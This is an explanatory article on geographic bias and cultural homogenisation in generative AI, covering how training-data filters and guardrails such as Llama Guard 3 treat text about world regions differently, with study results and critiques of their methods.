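# Geographic bias and cultural homogenisation in generative AI

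## What geographic bias and cultural homogenisation mean

Geographical erasure occurs when a language model gives a country a much lower probability than a chosen reference would. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) uses each country's share of all English speakers as the reference and illustrates the problem with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada.

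Geographical erasure is one form of geographic bias. An AI system has geographic bias if it systematically treats places, or text about places, differently in ways the task does not justify. A chatbot that gives 911 as the emergency number for Mexico and 112 for Spain is not biased, because both answers are correct. Cultural homogenisation is a loss of variety in which outputs about different places, or texts that different people write with a model's help, become more alike.

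Researchers have often defined geographic bias more narrowly. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) defined it as systemic error in predictions about locations. This works where a true value exists, such as a population figure, but less well for the subjective topics on which they also report bias, because nobody can say what the correct answer would be. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the term to preferences for locations and excludes nationality, ethnicity and language. That separation is difficult in practice because so much text about a place is about its people. Unlike the wider definition, neither of these covers a filter that deletes a sentence about Honduras before any model has learned from it.

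### From web text to answer

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing from those probabilities, one word at a time. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. Places can fare differently at this step and at every step before and after it.

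For a web page about a town in Honduras to enter a model's training data, somebody must first write it in a form that a crawler can collect. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) points out that text in smaller languages, oral traditions and local archives behind paywalls leave little trace in what crawlers collect. A pretraining filter, which is a word list or classifier, then removes some of the collected text before the model trains on it. One listed word can be enough to remove the page, whatever the page is about. If the page is kept, it slightly changes the model's probabilities, along with a great many other pages.

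After pretraining, models go through preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. This can change how a model handles places even though it adds little new text about any of them. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, on questions that did not say which country they were about. One answer to a French question about when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the United States constitution. For some open models, the paper also compared the pretrained version with the version that developers had trained to follow instructions. The later versions gave American answers more often, but they tended to be less biased between countries that share a language, spreading their answers more evenly across them. The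 comparison covers all the training after pretraining together, so it cannot show which part caused these changes.

More steps follow once people use the model. A company may send the model the user's location along with the question (a location cue). An image service may rewrite the user's request before generating a picture (prompt revision). A guardrail, which is a separate model or rule, labels or blocks prompts and answers. People then publish some of the output, crawlers collect it, and later models train on it. Schwöbel and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which a country that models rarely mention appears even less often in future text. They argue that this risk exists but do not measure it.

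The early steps have drawn attention because they may affect the later ones. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that some pretraining filters and guardrails mark sentences mentioning Central America as harmful far more often than sentences about other regions. They write that such flagging "could lead to" geographic bias and cultural homogenisation in what models generate. They did not test this link, because they audited filters and guardrails but trained no model on the filtered text. The effect might grow, shrink or disappear in the several steps between the deletion of a page about Honduras and a less detailed portrayal of the country in a model's output.

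### Missing, marked down, reduced to clichés, or all alike

People who complain about how AI treats places are often complaining about different things.

A place may be missing from a model's output, which *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) calls omission. Geographical erasure measures something similar using the model's probabilities.

A model can portray a place unfavourably without leaving it out. Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million queries that each named two places and forced it to choose between them, such as whether Germany or Brazil is safer. When the queries asked where people are smarter, most African countries landed in the lowest group.

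Generative AI may also present a place as a cliché, even a favourable one. Qadri and colleagues call this simplification, meaning that a rich culture is presented through a one-dimensional view. A related term, cultural flattening, means using the same narrow vocabulary about a place whatever the subject. Clichés do not always come with low ratings. The stock associations that Kerche and colleagues list include compliments, such as tall, blond Swedes and beautiful Persian poetry.

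Finally, outputs may become alike. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that ChatGPT-4o tends to answer Canada when asked in separate sessions to name one country. No single answer is wrong or insulting, so the problem is visible only across many answers.

Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, connects this sameness to the arithmetic of next-word prediction. Softmax is the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, which enlarges the lead of the most likely options. Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor for the way frequent expressions crowd out rare ones. The paper argues a position and offers no measurements, but the effect can be illustrated with an example. If a model gives Canada a probability of 20 per cent and no other country more than 5, a system that always picks the most likely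 word will name Canada every time. Most chatbots choose words partly at random, so the real effect is milder. But Schwöbel and colleagues point out that common methods of choosing words, which consider only the most likely candidates, push rare countries down further than the probabilities alone would.

Geographic bias and cultural homogenisation can occur separately, as a small example from Qadri and colleagues shows. In a study posted in January 2025, they collected 280 travel recommendations from applications built on a commercial language model. Northern Europe appeared in 28 per cent of the answers, and the city was always London. Northern Africa appeared in only 3 per cent, but those answers named five different cities, most often Marrakech. The evidence for variety within Northern Africa is weak, because 3 per cent of 280 is about eight answers. The unit of counting also matters, because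 a count by region shows Northern Europe as well represented even though Stockholm never appeared.

The distinctions have practical consequences. A developer who gets a model to mention Pakistan more often has dealt with omission, and may have produced only more repetitions of the same two facts about Pakistan. The problems do overlap, though. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, observe that a stereotype about a group also erases the differences within it. ("NLP" is natural language processing, the field that builds systems for handling text.)

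### What a claim of erasure has to state

Anyone who claims that a model has erased something needs to say what the output should have been, but much of the literature is vague about this. Liu, Goel and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and often had to infer the better output from the measurements. They therefore propose a definition with six components, each of which a researcher has to specify. The table applies the components to Pakistan and GPT-2, largely following their reading of the study by Schwöbel and colleagues.

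| Component | What the researcher has to specify | Pakistan and GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Who or what disappears | Pakistan, as a place where people live |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the disappearance | The probability of "Pakistan" after "I live in" |
| Background conditions | The social or historical pattern that the output should not repeat | Probably the unequal visibility of countries; Schwöbel and colleagues do not spell it out |
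| Base knowledge | The information that the output ought to reflect | How many English speakers live in each country |
| Alternative | A better output to compare with | A probability equal to Pakistan's share of English speakers |
| De-emphasis | How the actual output falls short of the alternative | "Pakistan" gets much less probability than that share |

Erasure occurs when an object of analysis that should reflect the base knowledge gives the target less emphasis than an alternative would. The alternative is one that repeats less of the background conditions.

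The base knowledge entry rules out many unfounded accusations of erasure. If a news article never mentions anyone's nationality, a summary that omits it has not erased it. This test is much less helpful when someone asks a chatbot an open question, because users expect the answer to draw on knowledge of the whole world.

The table's entry for background conditions looks empty, and Liu, Goel and colleagues criticise this gap. They argue that without a stated pattern of injustice, it is unclear why a model's probabilities should match population statistics rather than, say, the countries its users come from, or whether the harm falls on Pakistan or on English speakers in Pakistan. This criticism seems fair, but it applies to the step from "improbable" to "erased", not to the nine-to-one ratio measured in GPT-2.

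Liu, Goel and colleagues also encourage researchers to look for erasure in single outputs, which doesn't require a probability distribution. The French question that received an American date is a plausible example. French is an official language of 29 countries, not including the United States, and the answer mentions none of the 29.

### Compared with what?

Whether a model appears biased against a country or towards it can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose India had 10 per cent of the world's English speakers, a round figure that Liu, Goel and colleagues use for illustration, and a model completed "I live in" with "India" 3 per cent of the time. Schwöbel and colleagues count a country as erased when its share of English speakers is more than three times its probability under the model, so India would count as erased. If the baseline were instead an equal share for each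 of the 127 countries in their data, about 0.8 per cent, India's probability under the same model would be almost four times its share.

The choice of baseline also affects the results with real data. Mor-Lan and colleagues give countries that share a language roughly equal weight, so Honduras counts for about as much as Mexico. On that basis, they find that models slightly over-represent populous countries. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 means parity. If countries were weighted by their number of speakers instead, the same answers would appear to heavily over-represent small countries.

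Total population is the simplest standard, and figures exist for nearly every country. But it ignores language, and one would expect an English sentence beginning "I live in" to end with an English-speaking country more often than world population suggests. Counting speakers of the language corrects for this, but the data are poorer. The figures are often self-reported and include second-language speakers of very different ability. For much of central Africa there are no figures, and countries without them are left out of the measurement.

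Another standard is the population that uses the system. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. A standard based on English speakers fits these users badly. But a standard based on users leaves out people in countries where the service does not operate, and it changes over time. Use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, so a model that matched its users in 2023 would have needed correcting by 2026.

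Many questions should be answered according to what the user needs, not according to any distribution over countries. Somebody in Madrid who asks for the emergency number needs 112, and a model that says 911 in proportion to the number of Mexicans would give some of these users the wrong number. A good system would find out where the user is or give the numbers for several countries. By contrast, a request for a short story set in "a city" doesn't require any particular city, so it is reasonable to ask for variety across many stories.

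How much variety there should be is an open question. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues describe bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution, which can represent human expectations, goals or social norms as well as measured reality. Choosing the standard is therefore partly a value judgement. Facts can rule out some standards, as they do with the emergency number, and show what a given standard would mean for Honduras or India, but they cannot settle whether a small country deserves as much attention as a large one.

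Even the facts about a culture are hard to establish, because no census records what a country's culture contains. Mwesigwa warns that tests which define a culture as a fixed set of symbols or values risk stereotyping the people they are supposed to represent. A model could do well on such a test by producing the clichés that critics of simplification object to.

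## How filters on training text remove some regions more than others

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, usually for good reasons. The usual source is Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes regular snapshots of the web, and much of each snapshot is advertisements, repetition and unreadable fragments. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the losses for C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. About 1.1 billion pages were classified as English. Rules about punctuation, length and placeholder text reduced these to 395 million, and a list of forbidden words reduced them further to 365 million.

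The word list removed 30 million pages, which held about a fifth of the text left by earlier steps. These pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A local history or a court judgment is more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

These filters affect some regions more than others because they respond to a page's vocabulary, subject and mixture of languages, all of which vary between regions. None of the filters checks which country a page comes from or which place it describes.

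### How each kind of filter decides

A word blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word or, in some systems, only the sentence containing it. The list used to filter C4 originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a mistaken match would hide one suggestion rather than remove a whole document from a training corpus.

The words that trigger removal are often ordinary. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the C4 list and a second list, drawn from the hate-speech lexicon Hatebase, over recent web text. The most frequent matches included "sex" and "nude" for the C4 list, and "slave", "blacks" and "married to" for the Hatebase list. A list like the second could remove a page on the history of a Caribbean island, whatever its tone.

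Even if the list makes no mistakes, it can remove more text about some regions than others. Suppose pornographic sites supply half of the English sentences that mention a small country and 5% of those that mention France. A list that removed only pornography would delete half of the sentences about the small country and 5% of those about France. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the C4 list flagged nearly all the sentences that mentioned Central America, while two toxicity classifiers flagged few of them.

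A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. The best-known one, Perspective API, learned from online forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes everything above a chosen cut-off. Unlike a word list, such a classifier can take context into account, but it also reproduces its annotators' norms. If they found a local turn of phrase rude, the classifier will tend to score it as rude even in a friendly page. The name of a nationality can also raise the score if it often appeared in abusive comments.

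In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, one classifier flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that another flagged. Which groups lose the most text may therefore depend on which classifier a developer chooses.

Quality classifiers compare a page with reference text. The developer chooses text that counts as good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users recommended, and takes random web pages as the contrast. A simple statistical model then learns a weight for each word, positive if the word is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the random pages. A new page receives the score

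σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the frequencies of the words on the page, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The developer keeps the pages above a cut-off, or gives high-scoring pages a better chance of selection.

This score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, not how accurate or useful it is. If the reference text has many articles about English towns and few about Honduran ones, words typical of Honduran towns add little to a page's score and may lower it. Subject matter has a similar effect. If a country appears on the web mainly through its exporters' product catalogues, its pages will score badly when the reference text is an encyclopaedia.

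Some newer classifiers learn from a large language model's grades instead of reference text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes this method for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the large open corpus FineWeb. Meta's Llama 3 graded sample pages for educational value, and a small classifier learned to predict those grades and scored the remaining pages. The selection kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The regional risk comes from how Llama 3 grades educational value, which is harder to inspect than a list of reference pages.

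Language identification can remove English text as well as text in other languages. A classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer sets a minimum, which was 0.5 for Meta's original LLaMA, 0.65 for FineWeb and 0.99 for C4. The estimate usually covers the whole page, so if a hotel in Taipei describes its rooms in English and then in Chinese, the filter can remove both versions. Names of people, places and products can also lower the score of a page written entirely in English.

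### The older evidence on whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of C4's word list directly, by comparing the dataset with and without it. They sorted the pages by variety of English, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and United States census data. The word list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of pages in what the model labels Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of pages in White-aligned English. The model's labels are uncertain for web pages, which read little like tweets, but differences this large are unlikely to come from labelling errors alone.

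The list also removed many pages that it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and the clearly sexual groups made up only 31 per cent of the sample. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

These results concern varieties of English within the United States. The study's figures on countries measure where pages in the finished corpus were hosted. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 per cent were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06 per cent (roughly 50 pages) and Nigeria 0.03 per cent (roughly 30), although all three have tens of millions of English speakers. However, a Lagos newspaper that rents an American server counts as American. Because the sample covers only text that survived filtering, the figures show how uneven C4 is but not how much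 of this the filters caused.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring the filters' effect on places. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, from snapshots taken between 2020 and 2023, and used the places named on these pages to assign 6.5 million of the sites to a country. The country labels were 91 per cent accurate in a manual check. They then applied ten filters separately to one other page from each site. For most of the filters that give scores, they looked at which pages a developer would lose by removing the lowest-scoring tenth.

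Several filters removed pages from Asian websites at the highest rates. CLD2, a language identifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, though it removed only about 5 per cent of all pages in the test, so the gap amounts to several percentage points. DeepMind's simple rules for its Gopher model, which cover features such as length, repetition and common English words, removed 31 per cent of Eastern Asian pages and 26 per cent of Northern European ones.

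Part of the gap comes from subject matter. About 29 per cent of the Eastern Asian sites were about one topic, equipment and its quality, which most of the filters scored low. But when Lucy and colleagues held topic and page length constant, all four language identifiers still gave Asia the lowest scores of any continent. Regions with low scores also had more paragraphs in other languages on their English pages. Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than geography did. Those trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news sites, and most of them gave low scores to cleaning firms and estate agents.

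The pattern does not simply follow national wealth. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, and the Gopher rules were as lenient on pages from Central Asia as on those from Northern Europe. Within the United States, however, wealth does seem to matter. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2022 study of high-school newspapers by Gururangan and others, in which a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier gave higher scores to text from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. These findings are compatible because the prose of a school newspaper can vary with local wealth in ways that the average page from a whole country does not.

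*AboutMe* probably understates the regional differences. Its web text had already passed a language identifier with a score above 0.5, so the comparison omits the pages rejected at that step. Real pipelines also apply several filters in a row, and small disadvantages can add up.

### What has changed in newer corpora

Filters have changed since C4 and the snapshots in *AboutMe*, most of all in how much text the quality classifiers remove. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) scored samples of FineWeb with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. On average, 8.3 per cent of the text from before 2022 reached the required grade, and 9.7 per cent of the text since then. A filter that rejects nine-tenths of a corpus can alter the balance between regions far more than the C4 word list could. Whether it does depends on its pass rate for each region, which cannot be worked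 out from the overall rate.

Word lists are also still in use. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus that excludes web documents containing listed toxic words, following C4's approach. Toxicity classifiers now cover more languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers ran such classifiers on web text in nine languages, including Chinese and Polish. The developers did not apply them to FineWeb-Edu because they considered its educational filter selective enough.

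Developers have also become more careful with languages other than English. *FineWeb2* (2025) tests ways of adjusting its filtering limits to each language. An English limit on average word length, for instance, could delete normal text in Finnish or Turkish, where words are long. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones matched classifiers built natively for other languages, without adding an English-centred bias. This is evidence against the view that quality filtering must favour the English-speaking world. However, the paper notes that scores shift for languages absent from the classifier's training, so a single cut-off could keep a larger share of one language than of another.

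These improvements adjust the filters by language, which only partly corresponds to region. The English settings apply both to a Nigerian newspaper written in English and to a Honduran tourist office that writes in English for foreigners.

Newer audits have not filled this gap. *Data Caricatures* (2025) extends Dodge and colleagues' question about African American English to sixteen filters, some of which use a large language model as the judge. Because this is a variety of American English, the results tell us little about other countries. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines six corpora, including C4, RedPajama and Dolma, for a tilt towards American English. This is closer to geography, but an audit of finished corpora cannot separate the effects of filtering from the make-up of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*,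 a review from May 2026, states that quality filters exclude communities and topics, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2019 to 2024.

Developers' secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can only guess which filters were used for many popular models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and training data. They list ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not mention how the developers filtered harmful text. Google's report on Gemma has little more than a sentence or two on this filtering.

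### Changing the filter and measuring the result

To learn whether the lost text matters, researchers have to change the filter and measure the downstream effects. Ideally, they would train models that differ only in how their training text was filtered, then compare what the models produce about the places that lost the most text. Three studies do parts of this.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how filters affect mentions of people, grouped by sex and origin. They drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each sample. Using Wikidata, a public database, they labelled every person as Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial label also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, so it is only a loose measure of place. They then applied seven filters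 and counted the mentions these removed.

Nearly every word list and toxicity classifier removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The C4 list removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. Among Western women, pornographic actors were the occupation that this list and the other harm filters removed most often. Differences by origin varied with the filter. For both sexes, the C4 list removed a smaller share of the mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people, while the Hatebase list removed a larger share. A quality classifier based on Wikipedia removed a larger share for post-colonial men than for Western men (17.2 against 15.1 per cent) but a smaller share for post-colonial women than for Western women (11.2 against 12.7 per cent).

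These numbers are evidence against the view that filters work uniformly against the global South. However, the method recognises only people with an entry in Wikipedia and Wikidata, where Westerners are over-represented, and it ignores sentences that mention a country or a people without naming an individual. Stranisci and Hardmeier also trained no models, so their experiment does not show how the filtering would affect one.

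For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They varied the age, sources and filtering of the training text, and tested the models for general ability and toxicity. They did not test how the models handle places.

Their results are the best argument for toxicity filters. The table covers models trained on C4 as it was before the word list was applied. "Toxic output" is an average over three tests that prompt the model and score its continuations. "Recognition" is how well the model identifies toxic text after further training on that task. Both columns show the percentage change from the model trained on the full corpus.

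| Filter | Text kept (%) | Toxic output | Recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.9 | 94.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.7 | 85.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.5 | 75.8 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.3 | 60.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| C4 word list | 78.6 | −25.6 | −1.8 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. In one of the three tests, which used prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxic share of the continuations fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent. This benefits the same kinds of people whose text the filter may remove. The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tasks slightly, by 2.7 per cent on average. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of training text may explain the drop.

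The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier with a cut-off of 0.7, but it deleted 21 per cent of the text instead of 14. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Perspective API both filtered the text and scored the output. Even so, a developer who wants less toxic output has little reason to use a word list and accept the unintended removals that Dodge and colleagues found in C4.

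The lightest quality filter, by contrast, removed about 9 per cent of C4 but still raised question-answering scores by 2.5 per cent on average. Quality filtering has also helped with more recent corpora. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on equal amounts of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered corpus. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and university knowledge, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. Few developers would give up such gains, so in practice they mostly choose between quality filters.

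However, quality filtering increased toxic output by 7 to 11 per cent in experiments by Longpre and colleagues. A likely reason is that quality filters can keep harmful text at a higher rate than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85 per cent of all sentences but more than 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. *Apertus* treats educational text as already clean. Both results cast some doubt on this practice, although neither study tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

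Longpre and colleagues trained models that are small and old by current standards, and the expense of training limited them to one run for each setting. Developers now also reduce toxic output after pretraining. A pretraining filter may therefore improve a finished chatbot less than the table suggests, but the loss of text is unlikely to shrink in the same way.

Only the third study measures places directly, and it deals with images. For *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained versions of SigLIP, a Google model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. The first version's training data included only pictures with English captions, which was then standard practice. The second used pictures from the whole web with captions in their original languages, and the third used the same pictures with every caption translated into English. Each version was trained on 10 billion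 picture-caption pairs, and the researchers ran each training three times to rule out chance.

The English-only filter made the model worse at recognising places. On a worldwide test set of landmarks, the model trained on English-only data named 43.8 per cent correctly, compared with 46.2 per cent for the model trained on untranslated global data and 49.5 per cent for the one trained on translated global data. In one case, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. On photographs of household objects from 63 countries, translated global data raised average accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but accuracy rose more for poor households than for rich ones, and the gap between the richest and poorest homes shrank from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

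The models differed most in how well a picture's country of origin could be predicted from their internal representations. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, using up to 25 example photographs per country. On one test set, the classifier identified the correct country for 23 per cent of the pictures with the English-only model and 37 per cent with either global model.

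The translated global model, trained without the filter, scored 2.1 points lower than the English-only model on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, and about 5 points lower on matching pictures with captions in COCO, another standard test. Pictures from Western countries dominate both. A developer who looked only at these two tests would conclude that the English-only filter improves the model, which probably helps to explain the filter's popularity. In a test of concepts chosen by native speakers, the wider data improved results for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese material but left them about the same for Tamil and Swahili.

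*No Filter* shows that a pretraining filter can cause a model to know less about particular places, but applying this result to chatbots requires some caution. SigLIP, the model studied, matches captions to pictures and does not generate text, so the study cannot show whether descriptions of a place become less detailed or more uniform. The filter also removed pictures along with their captions. If a filter removes a Spanish page about Honduras, a language model may still learn the same facts from an English one, but a removed photograph of a Honduran kitchen may have no substitute.

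A short final phase of English-only training removed more than half of the advantage that global data gave in naming landmarks. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on the translated global data for the first five-sixths of the time and on English pairs for the last sixth. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and named 45.9 per cent of the landmarks, about two points more than the English-only model. The model trained on global data throughout named 49.5 per cent.

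## An audit of filters and guardrails on text about world regions

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found some of the largest regional differences in how automated systems label text. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, labelled 95.9 per cent of the audit's sentences about Central America unsafe, compared with 26.2 per cent of those about other regions combined. The word list that Google used for C4 matched 99.3 per cent of the Central American sentences. The sample was rich in text that filters had already flagged, so these figures do not mean that filters delete nearly everything the web contains about Honduras or Mexico.

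### How the researchers found the sentences

The researchers started with 102,727 English documents from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, leaving out documents with very few or very short sentences. To find mentions of regions, they searched for words such as "Honduran". They also used a program to recognise personal names, linked the names to Wikidata and looked up where each person was born. So a sentence can apparently count as a mention of Central America because it names an actress born in Mexico, even if it doesn't mention a place.

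The search produced 9,975 sentences. Only ten of the 17 regions reached the minimum of 50 sentences, and none of the ten is in Africa. South America, South-eastern Asia and Southern Europe are also missing. The regions follow the UN Statistics Division's *M49 Standard*, in which Central America runs from Mexico to Panama. Most people in that region live in Mexico, so the Central American figures may largely concern Mexicans.

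Each sentence went through four pretraining filters. Two are the word lists from the previous section: the C4 list of mainly sexual vocabulary and the Hatebase list of racial and misogynist slurs. The third is the toxicity classifier from Dolma, an open training corpus. The fourth, HateBERT, is a language model with extra training on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

### How a guardrail applies a list of harms

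A guardrail model is usually a language model trained to classify a text instead of replying to it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's answer, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it adds the numbers of the violated categories. Developers can also set their own cut-off for the probability of the word "unsafe".

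In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

Because the list of harms is part of the input, a company can change it without retraining the model. To teach the model to follow whatever list it receives, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A guardrail's verdict therefore depends on its list as well as on the text.

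The three guardrails in the audit use different lists of categories and classify sexual content differently. The July 2024 model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 categories. Text that encourages prostitution falls under sex-related crimes, and erotica has its own category. In *SALAD-Bench*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) built MD-Judge to judge pairs of questions and answers. It has 66 categories in six domains, one of which covers adult content together with toxic language and unfair representation.

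Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the widest sexual category of the three, covering any sexual reference to or description of a person. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third verdict, "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained stricter and more lenient versions of the model and gave this label to training examples on which the versions disagreed. A company using the guardrail can count text judged controversial as safe or unsafe, and the audit counts it as unsafe.

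That choice can greatly change the results. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies condemning it. In ten of eleven languages, the model labelled 40 to 50 per cent of these sentences unsafe. Including those it labelled "controversial" raised the share to between 78 and 85 per cent. The effect may be smaller in the larger version used in the audit, but the audit's regional table gives only the combined figure.

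Developers trained all three guardrails on exchanges between users and assistants. The audit instead gave them single sentences from the web, as if a user had typed each one. Web text such as an advertisement is not a request, so the error rates that developers publish may not apply here. One such rate comes from Meta's own test of English answers, in which Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the safe ones.

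### The results by region

The table shows the percentage of each region's sentences that each system flagged. The "Filter sum" column adds the rates of all four filters, including HateBERT, which flagged less than 1 per cent of sentences in every region.

| Region | C4 list | Hatebase list | Dolma classifier | Filter sum | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
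| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 108.0 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 3.0 | 31.0 | 116.2 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Eastern Europe | 76.2 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 100.0 | 44.4 | 19.0 | 74.6 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 70.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 98.5 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 |
| Caribbean | 70.9 | 3.3 | 27.8 | 102.0 | 31.7 | 39.5 | 56.2 |
| Northern America | 64.7 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 94.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 61.5 |
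| Southern Asia | 43.4 | 1.8 | 45.2 | 91.3 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Northern Europe | 49.2 | 9.4 | 32.7 | 91.4 | 11.5 | 28.9 | 41.3 |
| Western Asia | 34.6 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 24.7 | 38.7 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 90.5 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

Central America has the highest flagging rate in the table for the C4 list and all three guardrails, and the lowest for the Hatebase list and the Dolma classifier. The paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag Central American content is therefore wrong for two of the four filters. HateBERT flagged only 0.4 per cent of the region's sentences, but that is a higher share than in any other region except Southern Asia.

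### Percentages of an unclear total

According to the paper, the rates for regions and genders come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The rates therefore describe only flagged text, and they can rank regions differently from rates for all text. Suppose the web has 10,000 sentences about each of two regions, A and B. Filters flag 100 sentences about A, 99 of them through the C4 list, and 1,000 about B, 460 of them through the same list. The list then matches 99 per cent of the flagged sentences about A and 46 per cent of those about B, but only about 1 per cent of all sentences about A and 4.6 per cent of all sentences about B.

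The audit's sample is far from typical of web text. In the audit, the C4 list flagged 47.3 per cent of the sentences that mention men, and the Dolma classifier flagged 23.5 per cent. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment on unselected text from the same crawl, the C4 list removed at most 4.2 per cent of the mentions of any group of people, and the Dolma classifier removed less than 1 per cent. The guardrails also flag far less in ordinary text. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe (1.5 to 4.2 per cent).

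The published rates do not quite fit the paper's description of the sample. If every sentence had a flag from at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100 per cent in every region, but in six of the ten regions they add up to less. The sum for Western Asia is 80.5 per cent, so at least 19.5 per cent of its sentences had no flag from any filter. The sum for sentences that mention men is 76.9 per cent.

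The set sizes do not add up either. The flagged and unflagged sets should total 329,869 sentences, but the paper gives 308,308 for the combined set. Both problems could arise if about 21,500 sentences ended up in both sets, perhaps because a classifier's cut-off changed between two steps of the analysis. The combined set would then be smaller than the sum of the two, and some "flagged" sentences would have no flag. This is a guess, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

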